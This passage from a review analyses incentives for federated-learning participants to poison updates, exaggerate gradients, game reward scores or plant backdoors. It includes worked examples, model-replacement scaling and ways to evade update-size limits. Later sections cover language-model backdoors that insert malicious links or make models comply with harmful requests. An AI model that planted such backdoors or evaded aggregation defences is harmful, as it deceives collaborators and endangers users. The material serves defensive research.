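Squaring this produces the square of each part and a cross term. The cross term is zero in expectation, because $d$ is independent of the hospitals' errors and averages zero. That leaves

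$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta-\mu\|^2 = \frac{v}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2}{N^2}$$

Everyone who uses the shared result as delivered suffers the same increase, including the hospital that caused it.

With ten hospitals and $v = 1$, a hospital working alone is typically off by about a day. The hospitals' shared estimate has an expected squared error of 0.1, so it is typically off by about a third of a day. Now suppose one hospital tosses a coin to decide whether to add ten days to its estimate or subtract ten. This perturbation has a squared size of 100 and moves the shared estimate by one day. The expected squared error rises to $0.1 + 100/100 = 1.1$, which is worse than the 1 the saboteur would have had working alone.

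A milder perturbation would not make the saboteur worse off than it would be alone. For that, $\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2$ must exceed $N(N-1)v$, which is 90 here. At a squared size of 10 the shared error is 0.2, twice the honest figure but still a fifth of what the hospital could achieve by itself. The argument doesn't need the higher threshold, because any perturbation leaves the saboteur worse off than if it had been honest. The cost can be very small, however, especially in a large federation:

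| Squared size of the perturbation | Shared error, 10 hospitals | Shared error, 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100.1 | 1.01 |

With 100 hospitals, the saboteur has to send much wilder numbers to do the same damage.

Saboteurs do more damage when they coordinate. If two of the ten hospitals each toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract ten days, they add 2 to the expected squared error. If they both add ten days, they shift the result by two days and add 4. Both increases apply to the saboteurs' own error as well as everyone else's.

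A hospital can also limit its loss by relying less on the shared result. Dorner and colleagues let each participant blend the average with its own estimate. In the example with one saboteur, a hospital that knew the size of the perturbation would do best to give its own estimate a weight of about 53%, reducing its expected squared error from 1.1 to 0.57. The shared result would therefore still be useful after heavy sabotage, and the saboteur could also lose less than first calculated.

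Neural networks do not follow this formula, but noise harms them too. Dorner and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten characters, averaging the gradients of three writers at each step. A third of the writers added noise. A noise level of 9 raised the final model's loss on test data by 0.042. A model that classified the sentiment of tweets was more sensitive, and its loss rose by 0.079 at a noise level of only 5.

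Training over many rounds also gives the other clients time to repair the damage. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that even when one client replaces the global model, the distortion lasts only a few rounds, and possibly only one. A client that attacks once, early in training, may therefore end up with almost as good a model as if it had been honest. To do lasting harm, it would have to keep attacking or attack near the end of training.

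### Six premises

The calculation shows that random noise harms a saboteur who wants the true average and uses the shared one. To extend this to participants in general, the own-accuracy argument needs six premises:

1. **The attacker uses the global model as delivered.** A client that remembers what it added might subtract it again and keep a clean private copy, in which case $c$ is close to zero.
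2. **The attacker cares about its own accuracy and not about its lead over others.** A company that competes with its partners may accept a slightly worse model if theirs become much worse. Vaidya made the same exception for a would-be monopolist willing to take losses to eliminate a rival.
3. **The attacker's data resemble the others' data.** A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals might exaggerate its updates to make the model fit children better. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, describe situations in which a client with different data benefits from altering its updates.
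4. **The attack lowers accuracy on inputs the attacker cares about.** The maker of a backdoor may lose nothing on ordinary inputs.
5. **The attacker wants a model and not information.** A participant that joined to learn about its partners' customers may gladly accept a worse model if deviating reveals more about them.
6. **Someone who wants the model controls the client.** A hacker who has broken into a hospital's server has no patients to diagnose, so for the hacker $w$ is zero.

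One false premise may not be enough to make sabotage worthwhile. A client with a clean private copy can spoil the global model without losing accuracy itself, but it still needs a reason to do so. A competitor has a reason, but if it must use the spoiled model itself, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the advantage. A competitor with a private copy has a reason and keeps its accuracy. A federation that wants to rely on the own-accuracy argument therefore has to consider the premises together.

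A federation can learn something about the second premise from public facts, such as whether its members sell to the same customers. It can check the third only roughly without seeing anyone's data. The sixth can change suddenly if someone steals a password, even though the organisation's interests stay the same.

### Partners who do not compete

The argument is strong against untargeted poisoning by a partner that does not compete with the others and has no private copy of the model. Consider small hospitals in different countries that train a model for a rare disease. None has enough patients to train a good model alone, and each will install the final model the server sends. A hospital that submitted noise would make its own diagnoses worse and take no patients from the others. Here $c$ is positive, $G$ is close to zero, and the hospital has a reason not to submit noise even if nobody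 could detect it.

The more the hospital needs the others, the stronger that reason is. In the worked example, collaboration reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.1, so a saboteur risks losing an improvement of 0.9. A large hospital whose own records already gave an error of 0.12 would risk very little, because it could go back to its own estimate. The argument is therefore most convincing for participants with the least data, who also have the least weight in ordinary federated averaging.

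Under this argument, participants have much less reason to put effort into training than to avoid major sabotage. If one of the ten hospitals contributes nothing and the server averages the other nine estimates, the expected squared error rises only from 0.1 to 0.111. A hospital that wants an accurate model might accept that small increase to save the work of preparing its records. Lin and colleagues treat this kind of free riding as a separate threat from poisoning, because a participant that copies other participants' updates may have a negligible effect on the model.

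## Can a participant gain by sending false updates?

A participant can gain by sending false updates in at least two situations. A competitor gains if it can make the others' models worse while keeping a good one for itself. A participant whose data differ from the others' can gain accuracy by exaggerating its updates, even if it doesn't intend to harm anyone. The argument that false updates hurt the sender's own accuracy excludes both cases, because it rests on the assumptions that every participant uses the global model as delivered, doesn't care whether its model is better than the others', and has data like theirs.

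### A saboteur that subtracts its own noise

Dorner and colleagues analyse participants who want a small error for themselves and large errors for their rivals. If $e_i$ is the expected squared error of participant $i$, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_j \;-\; \lambda\, e_i$$

The first term is the average error of the other participants. The positive number $\lambda$ is the weight the participant puts on its own error. A participant with a very large $\lambda$ cares almost only about its own accuracy, which is the assumption behind the own-accuracy argument.

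If every participant had to use the shared result as delivered, a perturbation that raised everyone's error by $D$ would change the saboteur's reward by $D(1-\lambda)$. The saboteur would therefore gain only if $\lambda$ were below 1, meaning that it cared less about avoiding its own errors than about increasing its rivals'.

However, a saboteur knows what it added. In the example with ten hospitals, adding or subtracting ten days at random moves the shared estimate $\theta$ by one day, in a direction that only the saboteur knows. It can undo this for itself by computing

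$$\theta - \frac{d}{N}$$

where $d$ is its perturbation. The result is exactly the average that the server would have produced from honest reports, so the saboteur's expected squared error returns to 0.1. The other nine hospitals are left with 1.1, or about 0.57 if they blend in their own estimates optimally.

The reward is $0.1 - 0.1\lambda$ for honesty and $1.1 - 0.1\lambda$ for sabotage, or $0.57 - 0.1\lambda$ for sabotage against well-prepared victims. The $\lambda$ term is the same in all three cases, so sabotage brings a higher reward however much the hospital values its own accuracy, provided it benefits at all from its rivals' errors. Dorner and colleagues prove this in general for a single round of averaging. A participant's expected error depends on the noise that the others add and on how far it relies on its own data, but not on its own perturbation, so $c = 0$ in the notation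 of the previous section.

### How far the lying goes

With one saboteur among ten hospitals, the errors look like this:

| Squared size of the perturbation | Saboteur's error | Others' error if they trust the shared result | Others' error if they blend it optimally with their own estimate | Weight on their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 10% |
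| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.99 | 99% |

The saboteur gains by adding more noise as long as the victims give the shared result any weight. But while the noise is finite, the victims do best to give that result some weight, however small. So the game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by changing only their own) in which every participant's manipulation is finite. As the noise grows without bound, the victims' error approaches 1, the error each hospital could achieve alone, so their benefit from collaborating shrinks to zero.

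Unlimited lying isn't very realistic, though. A hospital can't report that patients recover in minus forty days and expect anyone to believe it. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues cap the squared size of the random noise at some $A^2$. An equilibrium then exists, and in it every participant adds as much noise as the cap allows. With an honest squared error of 1 for each hospital's own estimate, everyone ends up with

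$$\frac{1 + A^2}{N + A^2}$$

If the cap equals the ordinary sampling error, so that $A^2 = 1$, ten hospitals each end up with an error of 0.18. That is nearly twice the 0.1 they would get if all were honest, but far better than the 1 they would get alone. At $A^2 = 100$ the error is 0.92, so taking part gains them little. The impossibility result therefore applies to federations that accept any number a client sends. When clients must send plausible values, competition makes the shared result worse but not useless, and all ten hospitals would prefer an enforceable agreement to report honestly.

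### What changes over many rounds of training

Subtracting $d/N$ works because the server takes a plain average and there are no later rounds. But training a model usually takes hundreds of rounds. Noise that a client adds in round 1 changes the global model from which all the clients compute their updates in round 2, and those updates affect later rounds. The client cannot undo this by subtraction, because it does not know what updates the others would have sent from a model without its noise.

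When training runs for many rounds, Dorner and colleagues let a client correct only for the noise it added in the last round. They also assume that the loss is a bowl-shaped function with a single minimum and that attacks consist of random noise, in an amount the client fixes before training starts. Their analysis therefore does not cover a client that pushes the model in a chosen direction or adapts to what it observes. In their experiments with neural networks, the saboteur's reward before any penalties is the final loss of the shared model, without subtracting the loss of the saboteur's own model, so the results don't show whether it could have kept a good model for itself. Replacing the average with a median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but saboteurs could compensate by adding more.

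The last round remains easy to exploit. No client trains on the final model within the federation, so a participant that added noise to its update can subtract that noise exactly.

### Stealing a better model during training

Zhang and Ye tried to solve the harder problem of keeping a good private model throughout training. They used three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). They split each collection evenly among 50 clients, so every client had the same mix of images, and ran 40 rounds with six rules for combining updates. Either 20% or 40% of the clients were attackers working together.

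Each attacker maintains several models:

1. A "malicious" model follows the global model from round to round. The attacker trains it on real data, corrupts the resulting update and sends that to the server.
2. A private model never reaches the server. The attackers average their private gradients among themselves, so this model learns from the data of all of them.
3. An "error" model takes in only the corrupted updates, and so records what the corruption does to a model.
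4. The attacker sets aside a fifth of its data and uses it to fit a formula that weighs the outputs of these three models against each other. The weighted combination is the model that the attacker actually uses. It also trains the private model to imitate the combination.

This is much less exact than subtracting a known number, but it does not require the attackers to know how the server combines updates.

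On the colour photographs with plain averaging, the global model was 61.28% accurate when nobody attacked. When 40% of clients used an attack called LIE, which hides harmful noise within the normal variation between clients, the global model's accuracy fell to 41.43%, while the attackers' own model reached 52.24%. The attackers' model was almost 11 points more accurate than the honest clients' model, but 9 points less accurate than the model they would have shared if they had all trained honestly.

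Whether that is a good bargain depends on $\lambda$. As an illustration, one can put points of accuracy into the reward formula in place of squared errors and count only the honest clients as rivals. Sabotage with LIE costs the rivals 19.85 points and the attackers 9.04, so it pays if

$$19.85 - 9.04\,\lambda > 0$$

or $\lambda < 2.2$. An attacker that values a point of its own accuracy at more than 2.2 times a point of its rivals' would do better to be honest. The same calculation for the other attacks that Zhang and Ye tested on these photographs, again with plain averaging, gives a range of thresholds:

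| Attack | Share of attackers | Global model | Attackers' model | Honest clients lose | Attackers lose | Pays if $\lambda$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 20% | 50.79% | 53.05% | 10.49 | 8.23 | 1.3 |
| LIE | 40% | 41.43% | 52.24% | 19.85 | 9.04 | 2.2 |
| Min-Sum | 20% | 54.90% | 57.55% | 6.38 | 3.73 | 1.7 |
| Min-Sum | 40% | 38.84% | 55.99% | 22.44 | 5.29 | 4.2 |
| FedGhost | 20% | 55.19% | 56.05% | 6.09 | 5.23 | 1.2 |
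| FedGhost | 40% | 54.40% | 56.47% | 6.88 | 4.81 | 1.4 |

The pattern holds across Zhang and Ye's whole study, which reports 108 combinations of dataset, aggregation rule, attack and share of attackers. The attackers' model beat the global model in 97 of them and trailed it in nine, always by less than 0.4 points. But in 106 of the 108, the attackers' model was less accurate than the global model trained without an attack, and in the other two it was ahead by less than 0.3 points. The own-accuracy argument is therefore right about absolute accuracy here, since these saboteurs nearly always lose some, but it fails for a participant that cares enough about its lead.

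The honest clients, meanwhile, often did worse than if they had trained alone on their own data.

Two features of the experiment make sabotage look more attractive than it would be for a typical company. First, the attackers are a coalition of 10 or 20 clients who share gradients with one another and hold 20% or 40% of all the data. In a test with Min-Sum and 20 attackers, their private model alone reached 50.18% accuracy, and the full method raised this to 55.99%. Most of their accuracy thus came from training honestly with one another. A lone saboteur among 50 clients would have only 2% of the data for its private model, and Zhang and Ye did not test that case. Second, they gave every client the same mix of images, and they acknowledge that attackers with unbalanced or unrepresentative data would gain less.

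However, when the task is easy, attackers can sabotage the global model while losing very little accuracy themselves. In one test with handwritten digits, 20 attackers moved every label to the neighbouring class and left their updates unaltered. Even under an aggregation rule designed to resist outliers, the global model's accuracy fell from 98.64% to 51.50%, while the attackers' own model reached 98.06%, about half a point below the global model without the attack. Digits are so easy to recognise that the attackers' own images were nearly enough to match that model, which fits the previous section's observation that participants who need the others least have the least to lose.

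### What is a lead worth?

Neither study measures $\lambda$ for a real company, but economic models of competition give some idea of its size. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use the example of taxi firms that train models to schedule their drivers. A better model means less time in traffic and so a lower cost per kilometre. Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the two firms' expected costs, and let $\gamma$ measure how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for interchangeable ones. If the firms compete by deciding how much to supply, firm 1's output is proportional to

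$$2 - \gamma - 2k_1 + \gamma k_2$$

and its profit is the square of its output. A rise in its own cost therefore hurts it $2/\gamma$ times as much as an equal rise in its rival's cost helps, and this ratio plays the part of $\lambda$. For fairly similar services with $\gamma = 0.8$, it comes to 2.5. If the firms compete by setting prices, which is fiercer, the corresponding ratio is $(2-\gamma^2)/\gamma$, or 1.7.

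Compared with the threshold of 2.2 for the LIE attack with 40% attackers, these figures suggest that such sabotage would be profitable for firms that compete on price but not for firms that compete on quantity. The comparison is rough because it mixes a market of two firms with a federation of 50 clients and assumes that each point of accuracy lowers costs by the same amount. A firmer conclusion is that a firm in this market never gains by raising everyone's costs equally, since the ratio is above 1 for every $\gamma$ below 1 under both kinds of competition. A competitor that must use the spoiled model itself therefore has no reason to spoil it.

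### When rivals share data at all

Competitors who would gain most from sabotage may also be the least likely to join a federation in the first place. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that two firms pool their data only if both expect higher profits. In the case where firms choose quantities, firm 1 agrees if

$$(2-\gamma)\,(k_1 - k_s) > \gamma\,(k_2 - k_1)$$

where $k_s$ is the cost that both firms would have after sharing. The left side reflects the firm's own saving and the right side the advantage it gives up. The firm with less data has no advantage to lose, so it always agrees. The firm with more data agrees only if its rival brings enough records.

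If the avoidable part of a firm's costs halves each time its data double, the firm will share with a close competitor ($\gamma = 0.8$) only if the competitor holds at least 39% of their combined records, and with a more distant one ($\gamma = 0.2$) only if it holds at least 24%. This threshold is higher when firms compete on price. It is lower when the model is hard to train, because each extra record is then worth more. In simulations with three and four firms, coalitions were likewise smaller when products were more alike.

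If the firms can bargain over how much to share, the smaller firm shares all its data, while the larger may share very little. With ten times as much data as its rival, $\gamma = 0.8$ and the same cost curve, the larger firm would share about 0.13% of its records.

Ordinary federated learning expects every client to train on all its relevant data, but a firm that joins can quietly hold records back. Dorner and colleagues point out that moderate amounts of noise in an update have the same effect as hiding a random part of the data, because an estimate from fewer records is noisier. A large firm that would openly offer only 0.13% of its data if it could choose thus has a motive to contribute less than it promised, and it could do so without sending any strange-looking numbers. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) models this choice explicitly, with two firms that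 first decide whether to train together and then each decide how much of their information to contribute.

*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) studies two firms that sell model predictions to customers, who all prefer the better model but differ in how much they will pay for quality. If both firms share everything, as in federated averaging, they end up with identical models, undercut each other's prices, and earn nothing. If only the weaker firm shares, both earn more. The stronger firm's model improves, and the two products become different enough that the firms need not compete for the same customers.

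For example, if the stronger firm has a quality of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weaker one has 0.4, their revenues in the model are 0.131 and 0.016. If the weaker firm's data help the stronger one reach 0.9, the revenues rise to 0.158 and 0.018. If both reach 0.95, the revenues are zero.

The own-accuracy argument starts from the assumption that a participant wants an accurate model, and even that can fail in this market. The weaker firm's revenue is highest when its quality is 4/7 of its rival's. If it improved from 0.4 to 0.7 while the rival stayed at 0.8, its revenue would fall from 0.016 to 0.009. The stronger firm always loses revenue when the weaker firm improves. Werner and colleagues design a training scheme in which both firms share and neither loses revenue at any step, but they assume that the firms, though free to leave, exchange information honestly. The stronger firm's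 incentives in the same model suggest that it might prefer to stay and send its rival bad gradients.

The two market models give different results for full sharing because they represent the firms' products differently. A taxi firm with the same scheduling software as its rival still has its own cars, drivers and areas, while a firm that sells the model itself has nothing else to offer. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes competitors all receiving the same final model as a particular problem for cross-silo learning. One proposal it reviews lets each organisation personalise the global model for its own services, which would restore some of the difference between them. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) also departs from equal sharing by letting firms contribute different fractions of their data in a market where extra data can immediately win customers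 from a rival.

Which case a federation resembles depends on what its members sell. Banks that jointly train a fraud detector compete mainly on other things, so they resemble the taxi firms. Two start-ups selling the same diagnostic software are closer to the second case.

### Exaggeration by a client that wants only its own accuracy

Clients can gain by sending false updates even when they aren't competing. Chakarov and colleagues consider clients who care only about their own accuracy but have different data. They give an example with four clients and a model that is a single number $x$. Each client has its own loss function, and the server looks for the $x$ with the lowest average loss.

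At that point the four gradients add up to zero. When everyone is honest, this means

$$2x + 2(x-1) + 6(x-2) + 2\left(x-\tfrac12\right) = 12x - 15 = 0$$

so $x = 5/4$. Client 1 would like $x$ to be 0. It multiplies its gradient by three and sends $6x$ where it should send $2x$. The sum becomes $16x - 15$, and training now settles at $x = 15/16$.

| Client | Loss function | Loss at 5/4 | Loss at 15/16 |
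|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^2$ | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | $(x-1)^2 + 1$ | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | $3(x-2)^2 + 2$ | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | $(x-\tfrac12)^2 + 3$ | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Client 1's loss falls by almost half. Clients 2 and 4 benefit slightly, because their preferred values also lie below 5/4. Only client 3's loss rises, but by enough to raise the average loss. Client 1 sent a true gradient at the wrong size, without adding noise or inventing data. In federated averaging, it could get much the same result by overstating its number of records.

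In the example, client 1 knows its own loss function exactly, so it could ignore the federation and set $x$ to 0. Real clients join because they have too little data to find their own optimum alone. A case with sampling error shows when exaggeration beats both honesty and working alone.

Suppose ten hospitals again average their estimates of recovery time, but one treats unusually difficult cases. Its patients take 14 days to recover on average, while patients at the other nine take 10. Each hospital now wants to know the average for its own patients, and its own estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If every hospital reports honestly, the shared estimate is about 10.4 days. That is 3.6 days too low for the specialist hospital, so the shared estimate's expected squared error there is $3.6^2 + 0.1 = 13.06$, far worse than the 1 from the hospital's own estimate.

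According to the formula that Chakarov and colleagues derive, the specialist hospital does best to multiply its report by about 3.6, to some 50 days. The shared estimate is then close to 14. The hospital's expected squared error falls to 0.22, lower than if it reported honestly or worked alone, because the other hospitals' steady reports dampen the noise in its own. The other nine hospitals' error rises from 0.26 to about 16.

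Finding the right multiplier is hard because it depends on the averages the hospital is trying to learn. Any multiplier between 1 and about 6 would beat honest reporting here, but only one between roughly 3 and 4 would beat the hospital's own estimate. A hospital that can use its own figure, or adjust the global model to its own patients after training, therefore has much less to gain from exaggerating than one that must use the shared result unchanged.

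Chakarov and colleagues also tested exaggeration on neural networks, with two honest clients and one that scaled up its gradients. Scaling up helped that client in recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, but only marginally in classifying the sentiment of tweets. They found the same incentive to exaggerate under federated averaging, and a weaker one when the server used medians.

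### When every client exaggerates

If client 3 in the four-client example also triples its gradient, the optimum moves to about 1.39, compared with 1.25 when every client is honest. Client 1's loss rises to 1.94, which is higher than if no client had lied. Client 1 could respond with a larger multiplier, and client 3 could then do the same.

If all four clients triple their gradients, the optimum goes back to 5/4, because multiplying every term of the sum by three doesn't change where it equals zero. But each training step is now three times as large. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step with honest gradients cuts the distance to the optimum to a quarter. With tripled gradients, each step overshoots and lands on the other side, 25% further away than before, so training never converges. If the server detected this, it could lower the learning rate, and then no client would have gained anything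 by exaggerating.

Chakarov and colleagues work out the equilibrium for a single round of averaging in which every client chooses a multiplier in advance. Suppose each of a very large number of hospitals reports how far its recovery times lie above or below a published benchmark. The hospitals' true values vary around a common average with variance $s^2$, and that common average itself lies some unknown distance from the benchmark, with variance $S^2$. When all hospitals have equally good data, each one's multiplier approaches

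$$1 + \frac{s^2}{S^2}$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $S^2 = 4$, every hospital inflates its report by 25%. The shared estimate then overshoots by 25%, and every hospital's expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.25. Even so, no hospital can do better by reporting honestly while the others exaggerate. If the hospitals do not differ, so that $s^2 = 0$, the multiplier is 1 and they have no reason to exaggerate. Hospitals with very poor data have no reason to either, because they cannot tell how far they are from the average and would rather rely on the others.

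*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) demonstrates an extreme form of exaggeration. In its experiment, five clients each held images from just two of ten classes, and one client could make the global model almost identical to the one it would have trained on its own data alone, erasing what the others contributed. When every client attempts this, the model fails to learn. The successful client gains no accuracy that it couldn't have had by training alone, so its motive would have to be that other people use the model. For instance, it might want a shared credit-scoring system to reflect its own lending policy.

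### Updates aimed at a score

Some federations pay or rank participants by a score, so a participant can gain by sending updates that raise the score without improving the model. If a server pays each hospital according to how much its update improves accuracy on a known set of test scans, a hospital might train on scans chosen to resemble that set. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a federation's exposure to this as the largest gain in score a participant can get per unit of harm to the model's real usefulness. It also defines a "price of gaming", the usefulness lost when a given share of participants behave this way.

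Rewards can also favour honesty. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme under which none of the tested manipulations earned more than an honest update. The scheme scores participants' updates by comparing them with one another, so a hospital has no public test set to target.

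## Does a backdoor lower the accuracy its maker cares about?

In most experiments, a backdoor lowers the accuracy its maker gets only slightly, if at all. Noise and flipped labels make the global model worse for everyone, so the saboteurs in the previous section needed a private model that was still accurate. An attacker who plants a backdoor can use the global model as it is, because it still does the ordinary task well and the attacker knows the trigger.

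### Two tasks in one model

Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2023), in *Get Rid Of Your Trail*, write the attacker's goal as a condition with two parts. Let $f$ be the clean global model, $\hat f$ the backdoored one, $T$ the set of inputs that carry the trigger, and $\tau$ the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Then

$$\hat f(x) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } x \in T \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

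To get close to this, the attacker trains on correctly labelled data $D_{\text{clean}}$ together with triggered examples $D_{\text{trig}}$ that it has labelled $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \; L(D_{\text{clean}};\theta) + L(D_{\text{trig}};\theta)$$

Take the skin-cancer classifier whose trigger is a small blue sticker. Suppose the backdoor lowers accuracy by $d$ points on ordinary photographs and by $a$ points on photographs with the sticker, and a share $q$ of the attacking hospital's own photographs show one. The hospital's loss of accuracy is

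$$c = (1-q)\,d + q\,a$$

With $d = 0.5$, $a = 90$ and a sticker in one of every thousand photographs, $c$ is about 0.6 points. The hospital can also reduce $q$ to zero by removing stickers before it takes a picture, which the other hospitals don't know to do. The accuracy that the backdoor's maker loses therefore depends almost entirely on $d$, the change in main-task accuracy.

### How one client can outweigh the average

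Averaging hinders a single attacker. If one of ten equally large hospitals trains on triggered photographs and sends the resulting update, the server multiplies that update by 0.1, and updates from the other nine hospitals counteract it in later rounds.

The attacker can cancel this dilution. Suppose it holds a share $s$ of the records and has trained a backdoored model $X$ that it would like everyone to receive. It sends the update

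$$\Delta = \frac{1}{s}\,(X - \theta_{t-1})$$

and federated averaging produces

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + s\,\Delta + \sum_{\text{others}} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_t^k = X + \sum_{\text{others}} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_t^k$$

The new global model is $X$ plus the honest clients' weighted updates from that round. For example, suppose a weight is 0.50 and the attacker, a hospital with a tenth of the records, wants it to be 0.62. The hospital sends +1.2 instead of the unscaled +0.12. If the others' weighted updates add up to +0.01, the weight becomes 0.63. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains that the method suits the end of training because, once the global model has almost converged, honest clients send back nearly the model they received, so their updates barely disturb $X$.

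Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced this technique in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and called it model replacement. In one of their experiments, 100 participants, ten of them in each round, trained a classifier for photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker wanted the model to classify green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. In a single round, it trained the current global model at a low learning rate on batches in which 20 of 64 images showed such cars, then multiplied its update by 100. Accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. An attacker that poisoned its data in the same single round but did not scale its update failed to plant the backdoor.

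Later in 2018, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, gave one client in ten the narrower aim of making a clothing classifier label one particular sandal as a sneaker. The client multiplied its malicious update by ten in every round. After three rounds the global model assigned high confidence to the wrong label, and it still converged to good accuracy on other images. The attack used no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor in the usual sense, but it shows how little a targeted attack can reduce accuracy. One extra mistake in a test set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

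A server can refuse very large updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes how an attacker would adapt. If the server accepts updates up to size $M$ and the attacker needs to multiply its update by $\beta$, the attacker trains a backdoored model that differs from the global model by at most $M/\beta$.

### Main-task accuracy before and after

The cleanest way to measure $d$ is to continue training from the same model twice, once with the attack and once without, and compare average main-task accuracy. *DOPA* (2025) defines its own attack's effect on accuracy this way. Other comparisons can mislead. On a collection of tweets, Lai and colleagues report that main-task accuracy was 1.94% better under their attack, CollaPois, than under the strongest older attack. This means CollaPois lowers accuracy less than the older attack, but it doesn't give the loss relative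 to an unattacked model, which they describe only as not notable.

Their attacker doesn't enlarge its updates. It first trains a backdoored model $X$ on data from all the clients it controls, and each of these clients then sends

$$\psi\,(X - \theta)$$

where $\psi$ is a random number between 0.9 and 1. Honest clients with different data push the global model in different directions and partly cancel out, while the attacker's clients all pull towards $X$. With 1% of clients under its control, the attacker achieved an average success rate of 91% on handwritten characters from 3,400 clients. The starting point also makes $X$ useful to the attacker, since early in training it performs better on ordinary inputs than the global model does.

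The best recent figures on both accuracy and attack success come from language models. In federated instruction tuning, several organisations adapt a language model by training it on instructions paired with good answers. They usually share only a small set of added weights and leave the original model unchanged. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. The poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to add an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a trigger. The four attacks used different triggers: rare strings of letters, an irrelevant sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical style of writing.

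All the clients in these experiments are honest, and the attacker is somebody who supplies data to them. The results still show what a backdoor does to accuracy, because the same study also trained models after finding and removing almost all the poisoned examples. Averaged over the four attacks, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy with poisoned data | Accuracy after filtering | Attack success with poisoned data |
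|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 44.7% | 45.4% | 76.8% |
| FreebaseQA | 63.0% | 64.9% | 80.1% |
| CoQA | 73.0% | 74.0% | 98.7% |
| NQ | 74.7% | 74.6% | 99.4% |

After filtering, attack success was zero in every case. The poisoned models were 0.9 points less accurate on average, but slightly more accurate in seven of the sixteen cases. Part of the difference may come from the filter, which also discards some good examples. An honest participant who saw only the accuracy figures would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

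The server's operator can also plant a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs training text from a fifth of the clients' gradients and uses another language model to build poisoned examples from that text. Across four question-answering domains, the backdoored model's answers to ordinary questions were nearly identical in quality to a clean model's. The operator's interest in a useful model, which several papers give as a reason to trust the server, therefore doesn't rule out this attack.

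### When the damage spreads or the attacker lacks data

Some attacks change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but others are largely confined to inputs containing the trigger. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in three language models of about seven billion weights each, with the attacker controlling up to four of ten clients. One group of attacks made the model express negative sentiment. With plain averaging, the attacks on the Llama model succeeded in 44% to 92% of cases when the trigger was present and in at most 3% when it was absent.

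Attacks meant to make the same model comply with harmful requests were much less precise. They succeeded in 43% to 57% of cases with the trigger, but also in 40% to 47% without it. When the server filtered out suspicious updates, the success rate without the trigger fell to 1% or less. Without that filtering, a company that planted this backdoor and then offered the model to its own customers would have a chatbot that often answered harmful requests from anyone. The argument that a backdoor damages its maker's own model therefore partly holds here, although a test of ordinary question-answering might miss the damage.

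Model replacement can lower the model's accuracy. In experiments reported in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 did this while making the backdoor only slightly more successful. An attacker who replaces the global model also has to supply a good replacement, which is hard if it has little data or its data are unusual. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a small pattern of pixels as the trigger, the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train $X$. With fewer, the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. For the striped cars and similar backdoors, 640 ordinary images were enough.

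A specialist hospital is therefore poorly suited to replacing a general model, unless it keeps $X$ close to the current model. But large differences between clients can also help an attacker. Lai and colleagues tested a case in which each client's data covered very few kinds of character and the global model was poor. Model replacement raised main-task accuracy from 39% to 74% in a single round, though such a sudden jump is easy to notice.

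### How many clients the attacker needs

A participant who only falsifies its data usually needs more help from other participants than one who also alters its update. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) trained language models with ten clients, all of whom followed the training procedure. When 10% of one client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked on fewer than 1% of triggered questions. With four such clients, it worked on more than 60%, and main-task accuracy remained fairly stable.

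The number of poisoned examples explains much of this. With one affected client in ten, 1% of all the training data is poisoned, and with four, 4% is. But the distribution of the poisoned examples also matters. When Zhao, Hu and Liu spread them evenly over all ten clients, which an attacker who controls only one client can't do, 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%.

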